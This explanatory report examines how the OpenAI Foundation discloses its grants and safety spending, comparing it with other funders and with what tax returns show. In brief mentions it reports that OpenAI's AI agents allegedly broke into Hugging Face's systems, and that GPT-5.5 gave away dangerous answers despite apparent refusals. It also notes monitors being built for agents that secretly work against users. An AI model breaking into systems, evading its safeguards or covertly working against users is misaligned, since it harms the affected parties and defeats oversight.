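Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the foundation was paying for things the company should pay for. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft were founding partners too, but they appeared to be contributing corporate money. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid from its own budget, the foundation's contribution saved the company money without giving RAISE US any more. A tax return can confirm that the foundation made the grant, but not who would have paid instead. The other companies' contributions suggest that OpenAI might have, and it could settle the matter by explaining how it decides whether the company or the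 foundation should pay.

### The Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026 for the first anniversary of the agreements, is harsher. It probably comes from the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, because its publishers describe a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own, and the coalition announced a letter that month asking him to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026).

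The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on control of the company "but not the intent". They accepted that Christiano's appointment satisfied the requirement for a second director who serves only on the foundation's board, but objected that the other nine still also have duties to investors. They also cited trial documents on OpenAI's dealings with businesses in which its directors have a stake. For example, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

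These contracts strengthen the case for publishing the foundation's conflict-of-interest policy, but they are the company's, so they are not evidence that anyone has misused a grant.

The verdict on safety is less reliable. Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the foundation disagree, the foundation's board decides. The critics wrote that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, but the clause places the duty on the company and sets no level for the committee. The critics also faulted OpenAI for removing safety from its mission statement, whereas Not For Private Gain rated the clause on keeping the mission unchanged as compliant. The two assessments may concern different texts, because the memorandum protects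 the wording in the foundation's certificate of incorporation.

Under clause 13, company employees can help run the foundation's grant programmes for free, so its spending on administration may look lower than the true cost. Neither group discusses how this affects grant totals. The agreement that sets out this support is not public.

### How OpenAI and the attorneys general have responded

OpenAI answered its critics most directly before the restructuring, when it told Bonta in the May 2025 letter that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Taylor later said at the trial that the foundation's role is to make grants and the company's is to make AI safe. If so, the foundation's grant records are the main evidence of what the charity itself does for safety, and leaving them vague is harder to justify.

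Bonta defended the deal in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying that his office had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI uses charitable assets for their intended purpose. He promised to keep a close eye on the organisation. Jennings said that her office was "not shy" about going to court, a remark Not For Private Gain quoted from the Financial Times. Both statements rely on the public trusting officials to notice a problem and act on it.

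California went to court on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the foundation and the company as defendants. The state based its case on its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not on charity law or the memorandum.

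Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The court has not ruled on the allegation yet. If it is true, it is a serious problem for a system of private briefings, which works only if OpenAI is candid with the officials. The lawsuit may make more internal documents public, as the Musk trial did, but lawyers in a case about a cyberattack have little reason to ask for grant agreements.

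## Grant announcements and voluntary grant databases

The OpenAI Foundation can announce grants before it reports them in a tax return. It has named hundreds of the community groups it supports and described some of its medical research projects in detail, but it has published much less about AI resilience. On 1 June 2026, it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and promised to share them publicly "soon". By early November, its news page still had no announcement of them. The best public record of a resilience grant comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that received $17.2 million to detect new outbreaks faster.

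### The People-First AI Fund

The People-First AI Fund supports local US nonprofits and has little to do with safety, but the foundation has published more about the fund's recipients than about those of any resilience programme.

OpenAI promised the People-First AI Fund $50 million in July 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups that December, and its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) covers the remaining $9.5 million. Readers of the announcements could therefore see that the foundation had allocated all the money in about a year.

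On 1 October 2026 the foundation announced another $50 million in grants to 163 groups in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists all of them alphabetically and profiles a few. One profile describes the Nashville Jazz Workshop's plans to make its concert archive searchable and to explore an AI companion that introduces newcomers to jazz.

The profiles don't include the size of each grant. The average is

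$50 million ÷ 163 ≈ $307,000

but this could be far from what the jazz workshop got. If ten of the groups received $2 million each, the other 153 would average only $196,000. The exact figures should appear on Schedule I of the foundation's 2026 return, which may not come out until November 2027.

The grants are also unrestricted, so the workshop could spend the money on rent. Its profile helps explain why the foundation chose it, but the grant does not require the planned archive. A reader checking a safety grant would want to know whether a description was of the grantee's plans or the grant's conditions.

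Some of the money will go to groups that aren't on the foundation's list. For 2026, the foundation opened the fund to certain community foundations and to regranting organisations, which pass money on to others (OpenAI Foundation, *Committing to communities*, 2026). One recipient, the American Journalism Project, invests in a network of local newsrooms. Like Schedule I, the list doesn't show which of those newsrooms benefit.

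### Medical research and jobs

The foundation's first life-science programme, AI for Alzheimer's, began in April 2026 with $100 million in grants. Its second, Public Data for Health, followed on 15 September with more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers anywhere can use.

Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, described three of the second programme's projects:

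- OpenADMET will create datasets and run competitions to test whether AI models can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug.
- CTD Commons will try to acquire the regulatory files of drugs that failed or that their makers shelved, and publish them.
- The University of North Carolina (UNC) will collect data from hundreds of tumours to help make personalised cancer vaccines more effective.

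These descriptions are far more useful than "medical research" in the purpose column of a tax return. A specialist could use them to judge whether a project was sensible and to check in a few years whether the data existed. But Mahajan and Trefethen didn't give an amount for any of the three.

UNC's Lineberger cancer centre disclosed its own share the same day, announcing that it had received $40 million, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). That leaves at least $85 million for the programme's other recipients. The centre may not have the whole sum yet, since funders often pay for a project of this size in instalments. UNC is a state university, so anyone could request the grant agreement under North Carolina's public-records law to find the payment schedule.

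Jobs and Economic Futures, which the foundation launched in late May, is harder to classify. In a footnote to the June essay on resilience, Zaremba described AI's economic effects as part of the broader resilience agenda, but the foundation runs the jobs work as a separate programme. The foundation could therefore count a job-training grant as resilience spending in one total and leave it out of another, so the two totals may not be comparable.

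The public descriptions of these programmes vary a lot:

| Source and date | Recipients | Amounts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, October 2026 announcement | All 163 | $50 million in total | Unrestricted, with plans for some groups |
| Public Data for Health, September 2026 announcement | Three described as examples | More than $125 million in total | Detailed for the examples |
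| AI for Alzheimer's, as the June 2026 essay summarises it | None | $100 million in total | Preventing and treating diseases like Alzheimer's |
| Jobs and Economic Futures, as the June 2026 essay summarises it | None | None | Understanding and shaping the future of work |
| AI resilience, June 2026 essay | None | More than $130 million in total | Four broad areas |

The totals for 2026 come to about $415 million, including the $9.5 million of community grants from earlier in the year and assuming that the foundation went ahead with the resilience grants. 凤凰网 reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion by early December. Some of the remaining $585 million or so may have gone to smaller announced programmes, such as one on AI forecasting for farmers.

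### The promised AI resilience grants

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to share updates on each of its areas "in the months ahead". Zaremba's essay, published ten weeks later, is the main update on resilience. It explains the programme's reasoning well but has only one sentence on the grants.

In early November, the ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's news page went back to about mid-June. Their subjects included city services, voice technology, health data, farming and new directors. None announced resilience grants, and the page had no link to a searchable grant database.

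Five months is longer than "soon" suggests, but the delay doesn't mean the grants fell through. The foundation may have been settling contracts, waiting to announce a large group of grants together, or leaving the publicity to the grantees. A lack of staff to write up the list is not a very convincing explanation, since the foundation chose and named 163 community groups within three months of their application deadline.

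Searching for grantees one at a time is slow and unreliable. A small laboratory might thank the foundation on its website without issuing a press release. A search for OpenAI grants also turns up grants from the company rather than the foundation, such as one to the Nuclear Threat Initiative that Scientific American covered. SecureBio's grant is the only resilience grant with a detailed public record, and no group that works on AI model safety appears to have announced anything comparable.

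The $130 million probably includes SecureBio's grant. If so, the grant makes up about 13% of the total, and at least $112 million has no publicly known recipient.

### SecureBio's $17.2 million

SecureBio's Detection team looks for dangerous new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Most tests look for known pathogens, so they could miss one engineered to be unfamiliar. The team instead uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without a target chosen in advance. The method has been slow, so its warnings could come too late for anyone to respond.

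SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* sets out what the team will do with the grant over the next year:

- It will cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from 14 days to three.
- It will raise its average output to 80 billion pairs of genetic reads a week.
- It will extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities.

Most of the speed should come from better logistics and automation rather than new science. The higher output mainly requires more money, because the laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but can't afford the supplies. The team will also hire outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system.

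A grant list would reduce all of this to a name, an amount and a phrase such as "outbreak detection". SecureBio's targets let outsiders check the grant's outcomes as well as its spending. In the second half of 2027, for example, they can check whether the team gets results in three days, and ask why if it takes longer. The details also show that the grant belongs to the biological part of AI resilience. It could save many lives if an AI model helped someone create a virus, but it doesn't fund work on the models themselves.

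The grant involves model safety indirectly, because a second team at SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. A charity that controls OpenAI is therefore funding an organisation that assesses OpenAI's products, the kind of conflict that a bare list of grants would not show.

SecureBio says it may spend the grant only on Detection, and that the grant doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio may research or publish. It also says the two teams have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables.

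A SecureBio staff member who worked on the grant has also described the negotiation publicly. It began with a May 2025 meeting with Yonadav Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When the staff member told colleagues that OpenAI was thinking about how to prepare for AI-assisted pandemics, they mainly responded that the company could start by not making models that can help cause pandemics. Shavit later introduced SecureBio to Zaremba, and both men moved from the company to the foundation while the talks continued. The foundation's relationship with SecureBio therefore started at the company, which no tax return or grant database would show.

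In April 2026, SecureBio's model-testing team was assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while the foundation was still deciding on the grant. The team's leaders knew the decision was pending, but they still published a critical assessment. On several tests, the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then gave away the answer by solving a closely related problem.

This is good evidence that the prospect of $17.2 million didn't silence the team, and readers can check it against the published assessment. It is weaker evidence about the future. The staff member worried less about open pressure than about assessments gradually becoming more generous, which one harsh assessment can't rule out. The company also paid SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5. Such payments are common in AI testing, and they create a more direct conflict than the grant because they go to the people who write the assessments.

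The staff member worried most that if critics demanded costly safeguards, OpenAI might point to the foundation's spending on biosecurity and do less itself. The staff member also saw some risk that developers would relax their own safeguards if they thought society had better defences, but considered this effect small compared with the benefits of the grant. Outsiders can watch for either problem only if they know the grant exists.

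The account doesn't include the date the foundation approved the grant or a payment schedule. The foundation was still undecided in April, and SecureBio announced the award in the summer, so the approval came between those dates. SecureBio also had good reason to present the deal favourably. A group that had accepted awkward conditions would be much less likely to write about them, and a group that the foundation had turned down for criticising OpenAI might keep quiet in the hope of a later grant. Voluntary accounts by grantees are therefore likely to make a funder look better than it is.

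### What other grantmakers publish

SecureBio's earlier funding is much easier to look up. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists its grants in a database that anyone can browse or download. One entry is a $3.43 million grant to SecureBio in February 2025 for its outbreak-detection project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory. The OpenAI Foundation's grant is five times as large, but a reader who doesn't follow SecureBio could easily miss it.

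The same $3.43 million grant to SecureBio appears in *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, part of the database of Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended grants and Good Ventures paid for many of them, so adding the two organizations' databases together would count this grant twice, for a total of $6.86 million. Good Ventures mentions the overlap on its page.

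Each entry in Open Philanthropy's grant database has a focus area, which Schedule I lacks. A $264,000 grant to the MIT Media Lab is titled "General Support", but its focus area is biosecurity.

Focus areas can also mislead. Open Philanthropy filed a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but the grant was for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Someone adding up AI safety grants by focus area would count all $2.32 million, even if much of the advocacy concerned other dangers. For a grant that spans two areas, the OpenAI Foundation could list both, with an amount for each.

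Funding records also help readers judge who is independent of whom. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz, whose fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. This connection doesn't make Redwood's findings wrong, but a careful reader would want to know about it, just as they would want to know if the OpenAI Foundation were paying the investigators.

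The Gates Foundation has long offered a downloadable database of its committed grants, which is far easier to search than its Form 990-PF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving to AI safety and related causes by donors such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists its recommended grants after each application round.

| Grantmaker | Fields | Updates | Main omission | Download |
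|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | Title, recipient, topic, month of award, amount | Continuing | How much it has paid so far | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy | Title, recipient, focus area, date, amount | Continuing | How much the grantee has received so far | Yes |
| Gates Foundation | Recipient, purpose, date, amount, length of grant | Continuing | How much it has paid so far | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recipient, purpose, amount, source of funds | After each round | Whether the donor has paid | Web page |
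| OpenAI Foundation | Depends on the announcement | When it announces a programme | Most individual amounts, and resilience recipients | No database on its news page |

It is hard to tell how quickly funders add new grants to these databases, because entries give the award date but not the publication date. A grant awarded in February 2025 may have appeared online in March or in September. A funder could fix this by adding a column for the publication date.

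The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the closest match to OpenAI's structure. Through a holding company, it owns a little over a quarter of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk's shares but has about three-quarters of the votes. It publicly names researchers and institutions that receive its grants, often with the amounts, so controlling a large company evidently doesn't prevent a foundation from disclosing its grants.

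### A common format for grant data

Databases are more useful when they share a format. Hundreds of funders, including government departments and private foundations, use a format maintained by 360Giving, a British charity. Each funder publishes a file on its own website under an open licence that lets anyone reuse the data. 360Giving's free search tool, GrantNav, combines the files so that a reader can look up a recipient and find its grants from many funders.

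The standard has ten compulsory fields. For SecureBio's grant, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Grant identifier | A unique code that the foundation assigns |
| Title | Faster detection of new outbreaks |
| Description | Cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to three, and expand wastewater and nasal swab testing |
| Currency | USD |
| Amount awarded | 17,200,000 |
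| Award date | The date of approval, which SecureBio's announcement leaves out |
| Recipient identifier | SecureBio's US tax number |
| Recipient name | SecureBio |
| Funder identifier | The foundation's US tax number |
| Funder name | OpenAI Foundation |

The recipient's tax number lets a reader match the entry to Schedule I even if the two records spell the name differently. If the foundation gave SecureBio another $17.2 million next year, a new grant identifier would show that the second entry wasn't an accidental copy of the first.

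The standard's compulsory fields supply most of what a useful record needs. They show how much the foundation has awarded but not how much it has paid, so the foundation should also fill in the optional field for the amount paid. Another optional field holds the name of the grant programme. If the foundation entered "AI model safety" there instead of "AI resilience", readers could add up the safety grants in a few minutes.

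A funder that publishes its grants file in a standard format could still write "general support" as the description or leave out an embarrassing grant. For US organisations, a reader could later compare the file with the tax return and ask about any recipient that appeared only on the return.

### The case against publishing more

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold individuals' names. A doctoral student with an alignment fellowship gains little from being listed in a permanent public database and might be harassed for it. The foundation could publish the amount and research topic without the name, which would still be more informative than the combined row on Schedule I.

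Organisations have a weaker claim to anonymity. A small safety group might worry that other researchers would trust it less if they knew it took money connected to OpenAI. That harm is real, and some good groups might refuse a grant to avoid it. But the researchers who would trust the group less have the best reason to know about the grant. SecureBio chose to disclose its grant and explain its safeguards, so readers can judge whether those are good enough. A US organisation's name will appear on Schedule I anyway, but the foundation's own list could be the only public record of a grant to a foreign one.

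Security is the most serious objection to publishing every detail. If the foundation paid to fix a rural hospital's computer systems, criminals could use a database entry naming the hospital to target it before the work was finished. A description of a biosecurity project could reveal weaknesses in a country's defences.

SecureBio's announcement is a good example of how to disclose a sensitive grant. It gives the number of new cities for nasal swabs without naming them, and mentions a search for gaps in the system without describing any. The amount, recipient and general purpose were safe to publish even though the project concerns engineered pandemics. Where even the recipient's name is risky, the foundation could publish the amount and programme immediately and add the name once the danger has passed. It could also publish the number of withheld names, so readers would know how incomplete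 the list was.

Most grants for AI model safety don't need to be kept secret. A laboratory may need to keep secret a particular method for bypassing a model's safeguards, but disclosing a $2 million grant to study such methods is rarely dangerous. Safety researchers often publish their results and usually thank their funders when they do.

Administrative cost is a poor reason for such a large foundation to publish less. Suppose it makes 500 grants a year and staff spend two hours on each public entry, at $100 an hour:

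500 × 2 × $100 = $100,000

That cost is 0.01% of $1 billion in grants. The foundation must already collect the names, amounts and purposes of its US grants for its tax return. Checking descriptions with grantees and reviewing sensitive cases would raise the cost, but even ten times as much would be only 0.1% of the grants. The objection would be much more reasonable from a charity with two employees.

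A better objection is that publicity could make the foundation too cautious. Staff might avoid an unusual alignment idea for fear that critics would mock the grant if it failed, or favour famous universities because nobody would question those grants. The risk is greatest for small exploratory grants, and the foundation could reduce it by explaining at the start that it expects many of them to fail. It wouldn't have to publish its internal debates or the names of rejected applicants, and a one-sentence description of each grant leaves plenty of room for experiments.

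The foundation might also prefer to announce grants together with the recipients, as it did with UNC. Joint announcements can include much more detail than a spreadsheet, but they shouldn't delay the basic record for long. If the foundation published a list within a month of the end of each quarter, a grant made on 1 January would appear by the end of April. The same grant could take more than 22 months to appear on the tax return.

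OpenAI has dropped a voluntary promise of openness before without announcing it, and it could do the same with grant data. A downloadable list would also make unannounced changes easier to detect than a series of web posts would. Readers who saved a copy each quarter could compare versions and see whether the foundation had removed a grant, changed an amount or rewritten a purpose.

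## Safety spending outside the foundation's grant lists

In 2026 OpenAI announced just over $1.01 billion in grants, credits and services for dealing with the risks and effects of AI. Only $10.5 million of this is clearly cash. These commitments probably won't appear on any list of the foundation's grants, because they seem to come from the company. The foundation can also spend money on safety without naming who does the work.

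### The company's grants and credits

The company's largest cash commitment was $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK's AI Security Institute created. OpenAI announced the commitment on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the sum as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million.

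The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 awards. Because the money is pooled, no single project can be attributed to OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI has no say in which projects win. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's money only increases the number of already vetted projects the fund can support.

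OpenAI didn't specify which of its legal entities would pay. The company very probably did, since the announcement is on its website and describes OpenAI as a frontier lab, and the foundation hadn't yet made its first full-time hires. Readers can check when the foundation's 2026 return comes out. If the foundation paid through Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit that helps administer the grant, Schedule I should list that nonprofit. If the foundation paid the British government directly, Schedule F should have a European row for $7.5 million.

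OpenAI's contribution to the AI Safety Fund is harder to establish. AI developers and philanthropic donors set up the fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) among the donors, but not how much each gave. It also names 11 grantees that together received more than $5 million, again without individual amounts. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users.

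In August 2026 the company awarded grants to 14 policy projects, this time listing cash and services separately. The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports the same split. There is little doubt that the company is paying, because the grants follow up on a policy paper it published in April and only it sells the credits.

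Most of the 14 projects are about jobs, taxes and public services. According to the summaries in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), two concern model safety in the narrow sense. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to detect and respond to uncontrolled self-improvement in AI systems, and the Council on Strategic Risks will train national security professionals in AI safety. If the cash were split equally among the projects, those two would get about $143,000 in total.

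The $1 billion commitment of 3 September is far larger, but it consists mostly or entirely of access to OpenAI's own products, and the company gave no figure for any cash portion. It is meant to help water utilities, electric grid operators, community banks and similar organisations find and fix security flaws with Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity models and tools. One passage of OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the sum covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, but another says all of it is subsidised access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) repeated the broader description, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* described the sum as credit against OpenAI's own products.

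The value of credits depends on how the company counts them. Suppose a water utility uses credits with a list price of $100,000, and OpenAI spends $40,000 on the computing. If the utility would never have bought the access, the credits cost OpenAI $40,000. If the utility would have paid full price, OpenAI has lost $100,000 in sales. The utility might gain much more than either amount if it avoids a serious attack, but none of these figures is comparable with a $100,000 cash grant that a laboratory can spend on salaries.

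Some of the billion in credit may also go unused. Organisations have to apply for it, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that the form guarantees neither funding nor access. OpenAI aims for organisations to use the credit within six months, by early March 2027. To check the commitment, readers would need to know how much organisations had used by then.

This $1 billion comes from a different payer than the $1 billion in grants that the foundation says it has approved. Daybreak credits pay for defence against hackers, not for research on whether models behave as intended.

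The latest commitment, $2 million for research on AI and children, overlaps with the foundation's programme on AI's effects on young people. OpenAI pledged it in November 2026 to a research network under an international coalition on children's rights. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the researchers will control their own conclusions, and the network will publish negative results too. OpenAI didn't name the institutions that will receive the money or give payment dates. If the foundation later announces a grant to the same network, it could be this same $2 million rather than new money.

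| Commitment | Clearly cash | Credits and services | Share for model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | $7.5 million | None announced | All |
| AI Safety Fund | Unpublished part of more than $10 million | None announced | Much of it; some grants are for biosecurity or cybersecurity |
| Policy grants | $1 million | Up to $1 million | Two of 14 projects |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | No separate figure | Up to $1 billion | None directly |
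| Research on children | $2 million | None announced | Unclear |

No law requires the company to publish a list like this. A business's tax return is confidential, and a recipient's Form 990 can leave out the donor's name. Free credits may not appear on the recipient's return, because charities generally don't report donated services as contributions.

OpenAI's largest safety expense is probably its own research, which isn't a gift. Anthropic wrote in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. OpenAI's research may reduce risk more than many grants would, but it can't count toward the foundation's $25 billion because the foundation doesn't pay for it.

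### The foundation's staff and contractors

The foundation could hire people to test models instead of giving a laboratory a grant to do it. Their salaries wouldn't appear on Schedule I, but a reader can estimate this kind of spending from the programme descriptions in Part III:

direct spending = the programme's total expenses − grants included in that total

If the foundation reported AI resilience as one programme with $200 million in expenses and $180 million in grants, the remaining $20 million would be direct spending. That would include the cost of choosing grantees as well as any research.

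Contractors are slightly more visible. Part VII of the return lists the five highest-paid independent contractors that received more than $100,000, with the amount and the type of service. A laboratory with a $10 million testing contract would normally be on that list. But a charity that sells billions of dollars of shares may pay more than that to banks and law firms, and if five of them received over $10 million each, the laboratory would not be listed. If the laboratory received the same amount as a grant, it would appear on Schedule I regardless of how many larger grants the charity made.

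A grant supports the recipient's own work, whereas a contract buys a service for the foundation and might give it control over the results. For research that could embarrass OpenAI, a grant is usually better because the recipient can publish without asking permission.

This route is probably small so far. Taylor indicated at the Musk trial that the foundation had no staff dedicated to AI safety research.

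### Investments for charitable purposes

A charity can also advance its mission by lending money to an organisation or buying shares in it, even if it expects a poor financial return. Suppose the foundation lends $10 million to a start-up that builds tools for testing AI models. Because the start-up should repay the loan, the foundation reports no expense in Part IX and no grant on Schedule I. It records the loan on its balance sheet as a programme-related investment.

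The foundation would have to itemise these investments on Schedule D only if they made up at least 5% of its total assets, or about $8.35 billion. So it could put $8 billion into safety start-ups and report a single total without naming any of them. If it classified its OpenAI stake as programme-related too, the total would far exceed the threshold and the foundation would have to itemise the investments.

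Investments can also inflate a running total. If the start-up repays its $10 million in 2029 and the foundation lends the money to another laboratory, the two announcements will add up to $20 million, although the foundation never had more than $10 million at risk at once. Both loans could be useful, and reusing the money is one of the main attractions of lending, but a reader comparing loans with grants needs to know how much has been repaid.

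The March promise to "invest" $1 billion could include charitable investments in AI safety, but there is no sign that the foundation has made any.

### A $10 million grant through an intermediary

A large funder often gives money to an intermediary that knows the field and chooses smaller grantees. Suppose that in October 2026 the foundation pays $10 million to a US nonprofit that funds AI safety research. By the end of its financial year on 30 June 2027, the intermediary has given $4 million to one US laboratory, $2 million to another and $2 million to a British university, and spent $500,000 on staff and other costs. It gives the last $1.5 million to a third US laboratory in the following year. The first laboratory pays a US university $1 million of its grant to run some of the experiments.

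If everyone uses the full filing extension, the public record will look like this:

| Return | Relevant entries | Filing deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation, 2026 | $10 million to the intermediary, by name | 15 November 2027 |
| Intermediary, year to June 2027 | $10 million from an unnamed donor; $4 million and $2 million to named US laboratories; $2 million to "Europe" | 15 May 2028 |
| First laboratory, 2027 | $4 million from an unnamed donor; $1 million to a named US university | 15 November 2028 |
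| Intermediary, year to June 2028 | $1.5 million to the third US laboratory, by name | 15 May 2029 |

The foundation's return does not name any of the three laboratories, so a reader who searches it could wrongly conclude that the foundation gave them no money. The full path of the money takes more than two and a half years to become public, and the British university's name may never appear.

Adding up all the grants on these returns causes the opposite mistake. In millions of dollars, they come to

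10 + (4 + 2 + 2 + 1.5) + 1 = 20.5

although the foundation supplied only $10 million. To correct the total, a reader has to subtract any grant that an organisation made with money from another grant in the same total. The intermediary passed on $9.5 million and the first laboratory $1 million:

20.5 − 9.5 − 1 = 10

Real returns rarely contain enough information for this correction. If the intermediary had also raised $30 million from other donors, its Schedule I wouldn't show whose money went to which laboratory. Attributing a quarter of every grant to the foundation would be wrong if the foundation had restricted its money to one kind of research.

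Donors to the AI Safety Fund paid into one pool. The Meridian Institute managed it until announcing in June 2025 that the institute was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over. If Meridian recorded its transfer of the remaining money as a grant, someone adding up tax returns could count the same dollars three times, once when the donors gave them, again when Meridian transferred them and again when the forum paid the grantees.

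The AI Safety Fund gave SecureBio a grant to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. SecureBio has therefore received money connected to OpenAI through this pooled fund, the foundation's $17.2 million grant, and the company's payments for model testing. Only the pooled fund combines OpenAI's money with its competitors' money, which gives OpenAI less influence over the recipient.

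Their independence from the foundation is the best argument for using intermediaries. If the foundation chose every safety grantee itself, researchers might hesitate to criticise OpenAI while their applications were pending. A fund with its own expert reviewers and several donors reduces that worry, and it can also make small grants that a new foundation has no time to assess. The foundation could keep these advantages while asking each intermediary to publish its final grantees and the amounts.

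### Donor-advised funds and personal gifts

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up legal ownership of the money but can recommend which charities receive it, and there is generally no deadline for paying it out. If the foundation put $10 million into such an account, its Schedule I would list the sponsor as the recipient, and the foundation could count the $10 million as granted before any of it reached a laboratory.

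The sponsor's return wouldn't reveal much more. It lists the organisations the sponsor supports and gives combined totals for its donor-advised accounts. It doesn't match grantees to accounts, so a $3 million grant to a safety laboratory could have come from any of thousands of donors.

Nothing suggests that the foundation uses donor-advised funds. It has little need for them because it is already a charity and can hold the money itself. They matter more for people who have become rich from AI shares. Anthropic works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

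Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have also pledged to give large amounts of stock to charity after their companies go public. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that such donors can deduct the full market value of the shares and avoid the tax they would owe if they sold them first. Some members of Congress are concerned about the lost revenue.

Such gifts could easily be larger than the OpenAI Foundation's giving. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to US philanthropy if both companies go public, as Stan reported. A headline might call a founder's gift to a safety laboratory OpenAI money, but the gift wouldn't be a grant from the foundation or count toward its promises.

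Even a well-documented donor's money can be hard to trace. Coefficient Giving's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, but AsiaOne reported that they haven't disclosed which one. Until they do, the public can't look up that nonprofit's tax return to see what happens to the shares.

### If OpenAI sells shares to the public

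OpenAI was still a private company in early December 2026. It had filed confidentially on 8 June for a US listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Kanchwala's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* reported in August that the company's finance chief had told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or earlier if growth remained strong.

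A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, review the documents before investors see them. The company must publish its registration statement, Form S-1, at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, the S-1 will be public months before the foundation's 2026 tax return is due.

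The S-1 would contain the company's audited accounts and the size of the foundation's holding. It would also have to describe significant transactions with large shareholders, which should include any large payments between the company and the foundation. OpenAI might also have to attach important contracts, possibly including the unpublished agreement on the staff and resources the company provides to the foundation.

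An S-1 is unlikely to list safety grants, because companies report what matters to investors. The $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is about 0.02% of the company's reported 2025 costs of $34 billion. The Daybreak commitment is large enough that the company might discuss it, but its accounts could still combine the cost of free access with the cost of serving paying customers.

The most useful filings for tracking the foundation's giving would come after the listing. A shareholder with more than 10% of a listed company's voting stock normally has to report a sale of shares within two business days. If the foundation sold $2 billion of stock on a Monday, the public would know by Wednesday, but the sale could take more than 22 months to appear on Form 990. Outsiders could see whether the foundation was raising enough cash for the grants it had promised, but not who would receive them.

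Anthropic, which listed on 19 November 2026, is an early example of how charitable pledges can appear in securities documents. It matches employees' gifts of shares with its own Class N stock. According to the cover of Anthropic's S-1, Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no vote, and they usually convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells to an outsider. A charity can therefore sell these shares for cash but generally can't vote while it holds them.

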